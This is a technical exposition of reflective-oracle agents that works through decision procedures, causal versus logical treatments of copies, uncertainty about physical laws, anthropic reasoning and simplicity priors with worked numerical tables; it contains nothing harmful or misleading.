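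The step that looks suspicious is the averaging. E runs W_A twice, and each run makes its own draw from the prior. One run may draw a world in which the agent is rich and the other a world in which it is poor, so E can end up comparing action 1 in the rich world with action 0 in the poor one. Suppose the agent has credence 1/2 in each of these worlds, with the following utilities:

| | Rich world | Poor world |
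| --- | --- | --- |
| Action 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Action 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Action 1 is better by 0.1 in either world. With separate draws, the difference that E calculates is 0.1 if both runs draw the same world, 0.8 if only the run with action 1 draws the rich world, and −0.6 if only the run with action 0 does. The four possible pairs of draws are equally likely, and the worlds match in two of them, so the average difference is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1. A shared draw gives the same average, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages, whether or not the two quantities are independent.

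E needs only one run. It could flip a fair coin to decide which action to try. If it tries action 1, it outputs 1 with probability u(W_A(1)), and if it tries action 0, it outputs 1 with probability 1 − u(W_A(0)). The overall probability of a 1 is EU(1)/2 + (1 − EU(0))/2, the same as before. The oracle's answer depends only on this probability, not on how E produces it.

### Two laws and two initial states

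For example, an agent might be unsure about both the laws of physics and the initial state. It has credence 0.7 in law L1 and 0.3 in law L2. Under either law, it has credence 0.6 that a device starts charged and 0.4 that it starts uncharged. Action 0 leaves the device alone and yields utility 0.5. Action 1 switches the device on, with results that depend on both the law and the initial state. If L2 is true and the device starts uncharged, the law itself makes the result random, with utility 0 or 1 equally likely.

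| Law | Initial state | Credence | Expected utility of action 1 | Contribution to EU(1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | charged | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.378 |
| L1 | uncharged | 0.28 | 0.4 | 0.112 |
| L2 | charged | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.036 |
| L2 | uncharged | 0.12 | 0.5 (fair coin between 0 and 1) | 0.060 |

W_A(1) flips a coin with probability 0.7 to pick the law and another with probability 0.6 to pick the initial state. It then runs the resulting world program, which in the last row flips a further coin of its own. The contributions add up to EU(1) = 0.586, against EU(0) = 0.5, so

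P(E = 1) = (0.586 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.543

The oracle must answer 1, so the agent switches the device on with certainty. The figure 0.543 is the probability that E would output 1 if run, and the agent's behaviour depends only on whether that probability is above or below 1/2.

If c is the credence in L1, the value of action 1 is 0.70c + 0.32(1 − c) = 0.32 + 0.38c. This equals 0.5, the value of action 0, when c = 0.18/0.38 = 9/19, or about 0.474.

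| Credence in L1 | EU(1) | P(E = 1) | The agent's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.586 | 0.543 | 1 |
| 9/19 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 or 1, possibly at random |
| 0.3 | 0.434 | 0.467 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.320 | 0.410 | 0 |

In the tied case, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability x from 0 to 1. The two runs inside E don't depend on x, so P(E = 1) is 1/2 and the agent's expected utility is 0.5 for every x. The agreeing machine allowed only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1 because its output depended on the oracle's answer about it.

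Simulation would also work in this world, because it contains no other agent, but it can take many runs. An agent that knew action 0 was worth 0.5 and estimated the value of action 1 by running W_A(1) would need about 40 runs for a 95% chance of ranking the two correctly. If the credence in L1 were so close to 9/19 that the actions differed in value by only 0.001, it would need several hundred thousand runs. The oracle needs only one query, however small the difference in value.

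The prior can also include worlds that the agent cannot affect, or in which it doesn't exist. In those worlds, W_A(a) does not depend on a. Suppose the agent gives such a world half its credence and halves its credence in everything else. The new world adds the same amount to EU(0) and EU(1), so their difference halves from 0.086 to 0.043. P(E = 1) falls to 0.5215, and the agent still takes action 1.

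A world program that may loop forever is a more serious problem, which is why the theorem requires W_A to halt. Suppose action 0 yields 0.5 for certain, while W_A(1) loops with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns an outcome worth 0.9. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0 with probability 0.24. Under the oracle conditions for non-halting machines, the oracle must still answer 1. If the outcome is worth only 0.65, however, E outputs 1 with probability 0.46 and 0 with probability 0.34. Neither condition applies at the threshold 1/2, so the oracle may answer either way, even though action 1 is better. It would be worth 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 even if looping runs counted as utility 0.

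### More actions and more steps

With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on. Each comparison is one query at threshold 1/2 about a machine built like E, with the two actions being compared in place of 0 and 1. If the example above had a third action with a guaranteed utility of 0.55, the machine for the second comparison would output 1 with probability (0.55 − 0.586 + 1)/2 = 0.482. The oracle would answer 0, and the agent would keep action 1.

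Each winner is at least as good as every action before it, so the final winner has the highest expected utility. When two actions tie, the oracle may choose either, since both are equally good. An agent with k actions makes k − 1 queries and always halts.

Leike and colleagues use the same device for an agent that acts repeatedly. After each history of actions and observations, the agent compares the values of two actions. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and chooses optimally afterwards, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A machine outputs 1 with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the first action's value minus the second's, and the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. A program with the oracle can calculate the values as closely as it needs to, because discounting makes rewards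 in the distant future negligible. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated this result in their paper on AIXI, and Leike and colleagues proved it.

The proof yields a policy that may act randomly when two actions tie. An optimal policy that never randomises always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that a machine with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute one. Such a policy would have to take a definite action at every tie, and a program with the oracle has no general way to recognise a tie.

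### Where W_A comes from

Theorem 3.1 takes W_A as given. The proof only requires that W_A halts and returns an outcome in the table, so the theorem holds even if W_A is wrong about what the agent's actions would cause. The equation W() = W_A(A()) is a weak safeguard because it only checks W_A on the action the agent actually takes.

Suppose the agent in the $20 world has a faulty program in which action 0 leads to $0 and action 1 leads to $15. With utilities 0 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.875, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes action 1. The real world then pays $15, as the faulty program predicts. The equation and the theorem both hold, but the agent gets $5 less than it could have. Because it never takes action 0, it never observes that its belief about that action is false.

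*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that makes a mistake like this by reasoning about itself. The agent can take $5 or $10, and it knows its own source code and the code of its world. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. One such sentence is "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent proved this sentence, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this implication for a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore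 finds the proof and takes the $5.

Ordinary conditional probability can't replace W_A either. If we defined the value of action 0 as the average utility of W in the cases where A outputs 0, that value would be undefined whenever action 1 is strictly better, because A would then output 0 with probability zero and the average would be 0/0. An agent that knows its own program can therefore condition on both actions only when they are tied.

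So the construction needs a separate account of what each action would cause. Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory. They imagine someone overwriting the robot's output signal, which is a version of an intervention in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Pearl represents a situation as a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find what an action would do, one cuts the arrows leading into it, sets the action by hand and follows the arrows leading out.

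Soares and Fallenstein (2015) object in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this recipe is underspecified. It requires a graph in which the agent's action is a single node, but in an accurate model of the world the action arises from many transistors or neurons. The action is even harder to isolate if the agent runs on several machines at once. They also describe an agent that may overheat if it thinks too long, and whose actions require different amounts of computation. Overwriting the agent's output signal at the last moment would leave out any extra heat the agent would have produced by reaching that decision itself. They think a suitable graph could probably handle such cases, but they don't consider it obvious how to build one.

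A world that runs the agent's program twice raises a sharper difficulty. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Dividing by 3 turns these payoffs into utilities. Let action 1 be defection. There are two natural ways to write W_A:

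| What W_A(a) replaces | EU(1) − EU(0) | P(E = 1) | What both players do | Utility for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own output | 1/3 | 2/3 | defect | 1/3 |
| The agent's output and its copy's output | −1/3 | 1/3 | cooperate | 2/3 |

In the first row, defection is better by 1/3 however likely the copy is to cooperate. Both versions satisfy W() = W_A(A()) and the theorem, but they lead to opposite actions.

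Causal decision theory selects the first version, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends this verdict because a player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Soares and Fallenstein reply that an agent would do better to cooperate with an opponent guaranteed to act identically, because it is logically impossible for one to defect while the other cooperates. The second version also favors cooperation in this case, but it needs a rule for what counts as a copy. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent should have complete control over exact copies of itself and less over programs that only resemble it, then asks how that would work. Whoever writes W_A has to settle this dispute first, though using the oracle doesn't require it.

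An agent might try to learn the consequences of its actions by occasionally taking one at random. *Embedded Agency* also considers this proposal and finds that it can mislead the agent. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code and wants someone who doesn't steal. The interviewer may not predict a theft that comes from a rare random trial, so the theft may go unpunished and the agent may conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But an agent whose policy was to steal would never get the job. The agent needs to know the consequences of acting as it normally would, and these can differ from the consequences of an unpredictable action.

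Demski and Garrabrant write that, in decision problems generally, whoever describes the world with a hole where the agent's choice goes has already done "most of the work". W_A is a world with such a hole, so the criticism applies to the 2015 construction. It applies equally to Savage, whose table lists an outcome for every action before the reasoning begins, and to classical game theory, which starts from a matrix of payoffs. Fallenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they assume W_A. Their construction improves on the older theories because nobody has to list the other players, who can appear anywhere in the world program as ordinary code. However, someone still has to locate the agent's own output in every hypothesis.

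The objection about what should go into W_A seems to identify a real but contained limitation, because the theorem only addresses how to choose once W_A exists. If someone finds a better account of what an agent's actions would bring about, and an oracle machine can carry it out, the definitions of E and A don't need to change.

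## What does it mean here to be uncertain about the laws of physics?

An agent of this kind is uncertain about the laws of physics when it doesn't know which world program is the true one. The combined world program W represents that uncertainty as a random draw, so a single run of W can involve three kinds of randomness. The first reflects the agent's credence, because W begins by drawing one world program H from the agent's prior. The second is chance, which comes from H's own coin flips. The third comes from the oracle, when something inside the world makes a query whose threshold exactly equals the probability being queried. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), already distinguishes the last two for a single oracle machine, whose output depends on both its own coin flips and the oracle's answers.

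### Credence, chance and the oracle's answers

Suppose a lamp shows 1 or 0 each time someone presses a button, and three agents have different beliefs about it:

- The first agent gives credence 1/2 to a law under which the lamp always shows 1, and 1/2 to a law under which it always shows 0.
- The second is certain of one law, under which the lamp flips a fair coin at each press.
- The third is certain that the lamp puts the liar machine's query to the oracle at each press and shows the answer. Every reflective oracle answers this query 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

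Each agent can bet that the lamp will show 1 on the next press. Winning has utility 1, losing has utility 0, and declining has utility 0.4. The bet has expected utility 1/2 for all three agents, so the machine E outputs 1 with probability (0.5 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.55. Since this is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1, and all three agents accept. Their choice depends only on each action's expected utility, not on which kind of randomness produced it.

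A second bet pays only if the lamp shows 1 on both of the next two presses, and declining is again worth 0.4.

| Belief about the lamp | Probability of 1 on the next press | Probability of two 1s in a row | Second bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even split between two deterministic laws | 1/2 | 1/2 | accept |
| One law with a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/4 | decline |
| One law that shows the oracle's answer | 1/2 | 1/4 | decline |

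Under the even split, both presses depend on the same draw, so they always agree. The coin's results are independent of each other. The oracle's are too, because it answers each call afresh, so in this respect its randomness behaves like chance.

The second bet is also a single decision that depends only on a mixture, but this mixture is over pairs of results. Two sets of beliefs lead to the same choice whenever they assign the same probabilities to the outcomes that the utility function distinguishes.

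The line between credence and chance therefore depends partly on how the programs are written. A single world program could flip one coin at the beginning of time and make the lamp show the result forever. An agent certain of this program would make the same bets as the agent with the even split, and would conclude the same thing from the first press. W is itself such a program, since it flips coins to pick a law and then follows that law. Calling the first draw "credence" expresses the view that the laws weren't chosen by chance, but that view doesn't affect anything the agent does or observes. The agent's actions and observations do depend on whether the world draws its randomness only once or again at every press.

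The programmer of H chooses the probabilities of chance events such as coin flips, but the probabilities of the oracle's random answers follow from the requirement that those answers be consistent. For example, the earlier machine that queries the oracle about itself twice forces the oracle to answer 1 with probability of about 0.29, although that number isn't in the machine's code. An agent that is certain a lamp shows this answer can't also believe that the lamp shows 1 half the time.

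### Which laws a world program can express

Fallenstein and colleagues assume that a probabilistic program with access to the agent's own oracle can run the laws of physics, as in their cellular automaton example.

The equations, the constants of nature and the initial state can all be parts of a program's code, so an agent can be uncertain about any of them in the same way, even though physicists separate laws from other facts. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take around ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. The standard model has about 20 constants that physicists can only measure. Each candidate value of a constant gives a different world program, and each further decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits to the program's length.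 The program can also generate the initial state with coin flips instead of having it written into the code.

The hypothesis class includes ordinary computable physics, because an oracle machine doesn't have to use its oracle. Space doesn't have to be a grid either. The physicist Müller (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Idealism* that the relevant condition is a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, namely that some algorithm can take a description of an experiment and compute the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Many continuous theories meet this condition, and quantum theory can too, since its empirical predictions are all probabilities of measurement results.

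It is less certain whether our own universe meets the condition. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, observes that the standard model seems computable to any finite precision, but that the world once looked Newtonian to physicists. He argues that a theory of ideal learning shouldn't presuppose present-day physics, and asks which set of possible environments is sure to contain reality. The shared oracle enlarges the agent's set of possible environments by adding worlds that contain reasoners like the agent, but reality could still fall outside that set for other reasons.

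Some possible laws of physics are outside the agent's set of hypotheses. One example is a law under which a crystal glows if someone places beside it the description of an oracle machine that halts with probability 1 when it uses O, and stays dark otherwise. No oracle machine using O can simulate this crystal. If one could, another machine could simulate the crystal's response to its own description, then loop forever if the crystal glows and halt if it stays dark. The crystal's response would be wrong in both cases, but unlike a reflective oracle, the crystal has to be right every time. An agent in a universe with such crystals would have no hypothesis that was right about all of them. Machines with a stronger oracle could simulate these crystals, but there would be other crystals they could not simulate, as with halting oracles.

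In the 2015 construction, the agent's action is the oracle's answer to a query, so a world program that contains the agent has to obtain that answer somehow. It may still seem odd for a law of physics to refer to an oracle. In a different setting, Kusum proves a theorem about rules that restrict the probability of the next bit. The theorem also holds for rules that consult the oracle, but Kusum calls that dependence "rather unnatural".

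The program can run ordinary physics everywhere except at one spot, where it calls the oracle to get the agent's action. That makes the agent an exception to the laws of its world, which is close to the separation between agent and environment that the construction was meant to remove. Alternatively, the laws can make the oracle available everywhere, as in the cellular automaton, and the agent is then one arrangement of cells among many. This treats the agent as an ordinary physical object, but it requires a physics unlike any we have evidence for.

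A computable agent can't avoid the problem by limiting how long its hypotheses run. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs that run for at most t steps between observations. To consider them all, the predictor has to run for more than t steps, and so does any world that contains it. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to its own existence. The oracle removes this mismatch because the agent makes one query however complicated its worlds are, and the worlds can make the same query.

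### What the agent takes as certain

W draws a world program but not an oracle. Every hypothesis uses the same O, so no observation can change the agent's mind about O. Leike and colleagues likewise define their agent's possible environments as everything computable with one fixed reflective oracle. Suppose O always answers 1 to the agreeing machine's query, and the agent finds a box, supposedly connected to O, that answers 0. The agent will conclude that the box is not connected to O. Some of its hypotheses fit this conclusion, because a world program can include a box with its own list of answers to a finite number of queries.

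The agent is also certain about what a given world program implies. If the program always halts, the agent can use the oracle to find the probability of any outcome as precisely as it likes. Human physicists have no such oracle. Hutter describes string theory as immensely difficult to evaluate and quantum electrodynamics as a computational nightmare, but sets such difficulties aside when judging whether a theory is a good description of the world. The 2015 construction sets them aside for the agent as well. If the agent doesn't know whether it will rain next month, that is because it is unsure about the laws or the initial state, or because the laws involve chance. The difficulty of computing the forecast adds no uncertainty.

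Soares calls the missing kind of uncertainty "logical uncertainty" and expects any real agent to need it, because a real agent is smaller than its world and can't compute everything the world does.

The 2015 agent is certain about its own decision procedure too, because every world program that contains the agent has the program A written into it. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agents have beliefs about "universes", each of which describes how the agent behaves and learns as well as how its surroundings behave. Such an agent has to learn about itself in the same way it learns about everything else. Its actions are therefore evidence about other agents that resemble it, whereas in the 2015 construction the draw of a world doesn't depend on what the agent does.

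Uncertainty about oneself is useful when hardware can fail. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer. AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A 2015 world program can represent radiation that corrupts the robot's signal on its way to the motors, because W_A(a) runs ordinary physics from the moment the decision component outputs a. It can't directly represent a fault inside the component, because W_A overwrites the component's output. The programmer would have to model that fault as a later change to the signal.

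### A history of the world or a stream of observations

A world program returns what Fallenstein and colleagues call "a description of what happened", which can include events the agent never sees. In most other theories in this family, hypotheses return only what the agent observes.

| Theory | What a hypothesis takes as input | What it returns | Where the agent is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fallenstein and colleagues | nothing (H), or the agent's action (W_A) | a history of the world | inside the program |
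| Solomonoff induction | the bits so far | the next bit | outside |
| AIXI with a reflective oracle (Leike and colleagues) | past actions and observations | the next observation and reward | outside, though other agents can be inside |
| Meulemans and colleagues | past actions and observations | the next action or observation | inside |

Whether a hypothesis returns a whole history or only observations affects what an agent can want. Suppose an agent can launch a probe that will never report back. Under one hypothesis the probe plants a forest on a distant planet, and under another it breaks down on the way. The agent's observations are the same in both cases, so a program that returns only observations can't distinguish them. A utility function over histories can give the forest a higher value, so the agent can launch the probe for the sake of a forest it will never see.

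We can't use a history to predict what the agent will see until we know which events in it are the agent's observations. The 2015 agent makes one decision using its prior and receives no observations, so it only needs to know where its action enters the world. An agent that learns also needs to know where its observations come from. Soares regards finding the agent in a program as an unsolved problem. Almost all programs contain no copy of a given agent, and it has proved hard to define what it would mean for a program to contain one.

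### The cost of pointing to an observer

In Hutter's 2009 paper, a complete theory consists of two programs. The first, q, generates the universe. The second, s, reads that universe and extracts what one observer sees, much as a video camera at a particular place records part of its surroundings. Hutter proposes choosing the pair with the smallest total length among all pairs that reproduce the observer's past observations.

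Leaving out s would favour useless theories. For example, a tiny program can print the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on as one endless string. That string contains every finite string, including a complete recording of our universe, but finding the recording requires an index as long as the recording itself, so the theory predicts nothing. Similarly, a short program can generate every computable universe by running every possible program in turn. Using it for prediction would require specifying which universe is ours, and that takes about as many bits as writing down an ordinary theory of physics.

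Within a single universe the cost is modest. Hutter estimates it as follows:

| What the pointer selects | Number of candidates | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Sun, among all stars that have ever existed | about 3 × 10²² | 75 |
| The Earth, among the Sun's planets | 8 | 3 |
| One person, among everyone alive | about 7 billion | 33 |

The total is 111 bits, compared with about 16,000 for Hutter's lower guess at the length of the physics program. A heliocentric program has simpler planetary motions than a geocentric one, but its pointer s needs a coordinate transformation to recover what an observer on Earth sees. If both models fit the data perfectly, the heliocentric one is better only if it shortens the physics program q by more than it lengthens s.

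A simplicity prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so using 111 bits to specify one location reduces that location's weight by a factor of 2¹¹¹. The world as a whole doesn't lose this much weight, because there are about 2¹¹¹ such locations and their weights add up.

This has consequences for anthropic reasoning, the study of how people should update their beliefs on evidence about their own existence and place in the world. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Incubator thought experiment, a machine tosses a fair coin. It creates one man with a black beard if the coin lands tails, and two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard, if it lands heads. Each man wakes in a dark room, knows the set-up and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed tails.

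Suppose a reflective version of AIXI is in this position, and the shortest programs for its observations first describe the world and then locate the agent in it. One bit records how the coin landed and, if it landed heads, another specifies which man the agent is. The three possibilities then have relative weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the agent's credence in tails is 1/2. When the lights come on and the agent sees a black beard, this rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which an observer should reason as if chosen at random from the observers in its world, gives the same answers. The rival self-indication assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers, so it gives 1/3 before the lights come on and 1/2 after.

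But the result depends on the code for the pointer. If "the first man" and "the second man" each take one bit in every world, the second pointer's weight is lost where the coin landed tails, because it refers to nobody there. The three remaining possibilities have equal weight, so the credence in tails is 1/3. A one-bit difference is too small to support any conclusion, since choosing a different universal machine could change the program lengths by more than that.

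The conclusion is firmer for large populations. The pointers' weights sum to at most 1, so if the pointer to the first observer has weight 1/2, a world with billions of observers can have at most twice the weight of an equally simple world with one observer. The self-indication assumption would favour the populous world by a factor of billions.

Some observers also get more weight than others, because their pointers are shorter. Describing the first person ever born takes fewer bits than describing someone in the middle of a crowd, so an agent that can't tell which of the two it is will consider it more likely that it is the first. The only candidates are places in the world that produce exactly the agent's past observations. These include strange ones, such as scratches on a rock that match the observations when some elaborate function decodes them, but their weight is tiny because the function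 takes many bits to write down.

In another of Bostrom's cases, Eve knows that if she has a child, billions of descendants will follow. A serpent tells her that she won't conceive, because if she did, she would be one of the first two people out of billions, which would be an incredible coincidence. Reflective AIXI in Eve's place would reject the argument. It has seen enough to know that it is Eve, and the description "the first woman" is just as short no matter how many people come later.

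The answer is less clear if the agent's choice creates copies that can't tell themselves apart from the original. Suppose that pressing a button creates many such copies, which is bad for the original, but that a copy gains a little by pressing its own button. If the agent's program presses, a world full of copies needs no extra code, so the agent is probably a copy and should press. If the program doesn't press, a world full of copies needs extra code to override the original's choice. Such a world is therefore less likely, so the agent is probably the original and shouldn't press. For some sizes of the harm to the original and the gain to a copy, both patterns are self-consistent, and the reflective oracle determines which one occurs. The agent's decision rule doesn't account for this effect, because it holds the prior fixed while comparing actions.

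### Is the world a program?

One can read the hypotheses as claims about reality, namely that the universe evolves in a way some oracle machine could reproduce. The 2015 paper's wording suggests this reading, since the paper assumes that the laws of physics are computable with the agent's oracle. Soares also presupposes it when he asks which set of environments contains reality.

Wyeth proposes a weaker reading, in which programs are mainly a "building block" for constructing belief distributions with useful properties. Programs are easy to combine, and one program can refer to another or to itself. They keep these advantages even if the universe isn't computable.

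Wyeth's post supports this view by comparing two agents that use the same reflective oracle. One has separate beliefs about its actions and its environment, as if it were separate from the world. The other has a single distribution over the whole sequence of actions and observations, as if it were part of the world. If both agents' beliefs cover everything that is computable with the oracle, each gives every finite history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The first agent can therefore learn that it is part of the world, and the second can learn that it isn't. Wyeth concludes that the division between agent and environment amounts to an inductive bias, which enough evidence can overcome. If both pictures of reality lead to such similar beliefs, an agent's predictions don't commit it to either one.

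The weaker reading seems sufficient for prediction, and it avoids the awkward claim that nature consults an oracle. But it is harder to reconcile with the 2015 agent, which has a utility function over histories. In the example of the probe, two programs can predict the same observations but differ on whether there is a forest. If programs are only tools for predicting observations, that difference doesn't correspond to anything real, and the agent has no reason to prefer one history to the other. Unlike AIXI, which cares only about its rewards, an agent that cares about unseen events needs at least part of its programs' output to describe something real.

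### Starting from the observer

Both readings start with a set of possible worlds, and the agent is uncertain which one it is in. In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) starts with the observer instead and tries to derive the world. An observer's state is a string of bits that encodes its memory and current observations. The basic law gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the observer's current state.

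These probabilities are chances rather than credences. In Müller's example, an insect crawling towards the edge of a table has a high chance of soon being in a state of falling, even if it cannot believe anything.

In the simplest version, which Müller calls the bit model, the state grows one bit at a time. The chance that the next bit is 1 is the probability Solomonoff induction gives it, normalised so that the chances of 0 and 1 add up to one. Solomonoff's formula normally describes what an ideal predictor believes about a world it doesn't know, but here it is the law of nature.

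Müller then proves a theorem that explains why observers seem to live in a world with simple laws. For any computable process μ whose shortest description has length K(μ), the chances that govern the observer converge on those of μ with probability at least 2^−K(μ). From then on, the observer's experiences look as if μ were producing them, and the rest of the computation serves as an external world. *Algorithmic Idealism* describes such worlds as "extremely convenient (and hence meaningful) fictions". Since μ must generate one observer's experiences, its description must specify the observer's place in the world as well as the laws, as in Hutter's theory.

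In the lamp example, a Bayesian agent that gives equal credence to "always 1" and "always 0" thinks that one of these laws was true all along. For Müller, no fact settles in advance which law will hold. If the first bits are 1s, further 1s become more and more likely, and a law emerges from the sequence. A simplicity prior uses 2^−K as a degree of belief in a world, whereas Müller treats it as a lower bound on the chance of ending up in that world.

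*Algorithmic Idealism* is meant to agree with ordinary physics in everyday situations, but it differs in cases such as Boltzmann brains, which are random fluctuations of matter that briefly duplicate a brain and its memories. If the universe is large enough, there may be far more of these than ordinary brains, and someone who simply counted them would expect to be one. In Müller's theory, the observer is the pattern that all the copies share, so the question of which copy they are has no answer. What the observer should expect next depends only on that pattern, and induction from a lifetime of orderly memories favours continued order.

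The theory is unfinished. In the bit model an observer never forgets anything, and Müller is still looking for a version that lets information disappear while preserving the theorems. The theory also describes what will happen to an observer, and choice is not one of its basic elements. Müller replies that choice is not basic in any established physical theory either, and that free choice can be a higher-level notion. But nothing in the theory corresponds to W_A, so an agent that accepted it would still need a separate account of what would follow from each of its actions.

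## Can the prior cover every program that uses the oracle?

The combined world program W draws from a list of hypotheses that somebody has written down. If the true laws of physics aren't on the list, no evidence can add them, because Bayes' rule only multiplies prior credences and a credence of zero stays at zero. Solomonoff addressed this by listing every program and giving shorter ones more weight. Fallenstein and colleagues suggested doing the same with oracle machines. The resulting predictor could be an oracle machine too, so it could predict a world that contains it.

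Most work on this idea starts with prediction and adds actions later. A hypothesis is an oracle machine that produces a string of bits, and the prior has to assign a probability to every string.

### Why no test can screen out the looping programs

Some oracle machines print a few bits and then loop forever. Fallenstein points out that the halting problem prevents us from leaving these out of the prior, even with a reflective oracle, though it would be convenient to do so. Suppose some machine with the oracle could always determine whether a program keeps producing output. As in Turing's argument, a program D could run this test on its own code and make the answer wrong, by looping if the test reports that D keeps producing output and printing 0s forever if it reports that D stops.

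Letting the oracle answer randomly avoided the contradiction with the liar machine, but randomness doesn't help here. Even if the test only had to be right with probability above 1/2, a program could ask the oracle whether the test answers "keeps going" with probability above 1/2. The oracle's answer would always be right, so D could use it instead of the test's.

A prior must therefore either reject some programs that work or assign forecasts to some that don't. Fallenstein's first construction rejected working programs, and the later constructions assign forecasts to programs that loop.

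### The early construction

jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, describes an early version of the oracle that returned 0 for any program that does not halt for every oracle. "Every oracle" includes oracles that give wrong answers. Fallenstein's first simplicity prior relied on this rule. It counted a program as a hypothesis only if the program prints an endless string with probability 1 whatever oracle it uses.

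The early oracle can test whether a program H keeps printing bits under every oracle. The test uses a machine that picks a random whole number n, with some chance of picking each number, runs H until it has printed n bits, and then outputs 1. If H always keeps printing, this machine always halts, so its probability of outputting 1 is above 0 and the oracle must answer 1 at threshold 0. If H can get stuck under some oracle, the machine can pick an n that H never reaches. It then fails to halt, and the oracle answers 0.

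The program D no longer causes a contradiction. D loops if a bad oracle wrongly approves it, so D is not a hypothesis and the test rejects it. With the real oracle, D then prints 0s forever, so the test has rejected a program that works with that oracle.

The prior is itself a machine that draws a program and runs it. Because the agent has to ask the oracle about this machine, the prior too must keep producing output under every oracle. But a bad oracle could approve a looping program, and the prior would then get stuck running it.

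Fallenstein's prior therefore runs a "protected" version of the program H it has drawn, instead of H itself. The protected version finds each bit by the binary search and coin flips described earlier. Each round has a 1/2 chance of ending the search, so the protected version produces its next bit with probability 1 under any oracle. If H is a real hypothesis and the oracle is reflective, the protected version has the same distribution as H. To get the second bit, the protected version queries the oracle about a machine that runs H from the start, restarts whenever H's first bit differs from the one already printed, and returns H's second bit once the first bits match.

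The prior draws only one program to test, because a bad oracle might reject every program, and drawing until one passed would then never end. If the program fails, the prior prints endless 0s, and if it passes, the prior prints a 1 followed by the output of the protected version. The agent then ignores the cases that begin with 0. For example, if the prior's output begins with 1 with probability 0.4 and with 10 with probability 0.1, the hypotheses give the string 0 a probability of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

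### Letting the oracle fill in the missing output

The multibit oracle made nearly all of this unnecessary, because it fills in the rest of the output when a machine stops printing. The prior can therefore draw any program, with longer programs less likely, and run it without testing it first.

Suppose there are only two programs. One has weight 3/4 and prints 1s forever, and the other has weight 1/4, prints a single 1 and then loops forever without printing anything more. The second bit is 1 with probability at least 3/4, and the oracle divides the remaining 1/4 between 1 and 0. If the oracle assigns probability 0.6 to the looping program printing 1 next, the string 11 has probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the string 10 has probability 0.1. The 0.6 has no basis in the program's code, but the result is still a proper probability distribution.

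Fallenstein notes that the prior keeps the essential property of Solomonoff's prior, which is that it dominates every program. This means that for each program there is a constant C above zero such that the prior gives every string at least C times the probability that the program gives it. This holds because the prior draws each program with some fixed probability, which can serve as C.

Dominance limits how much better a hypothesis can do than the predictor. If C = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the hypothesis never gives the data more than 2¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the predictor gives it, however long the string gets. The predictor's total surprise (the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) is therefore at most 100 bits higher than the hypothesis's.

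### Drawing a program and testing it against the data

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor returned to the simpler single-bit oracle for their reflective version of Solomonoff induction. The multibit prior draws one program and uses it for the whole string, but a predictor whose hypotheses return one bit at a time must draw a program again at every bit, according to its current credences rather than its prior ones.

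It does this by rejection sampling:

1. Draw a program from the prior and replace it with a version that never loops.
2. Compute the probability that this version would have produced the data so far.
3. Accept the program with that probability. Otherwise, go back to the first step.
4. Run the accepted program on the data and output its next bit.

The chance of drawing and accepting a program is its prior weight times the probability it gives the data. This is the product in Bayes' rule, and starting over after each rejection does the normalising. Suppose that there are three programs and that the data so far are 11:

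| Program | Prior weight | Probability of 11 | Drawn and accepted | Credence after 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/9 |
| Always 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next bit is 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18. Without the rejection step, the probability would be 5/8, the same as before any data arrived.

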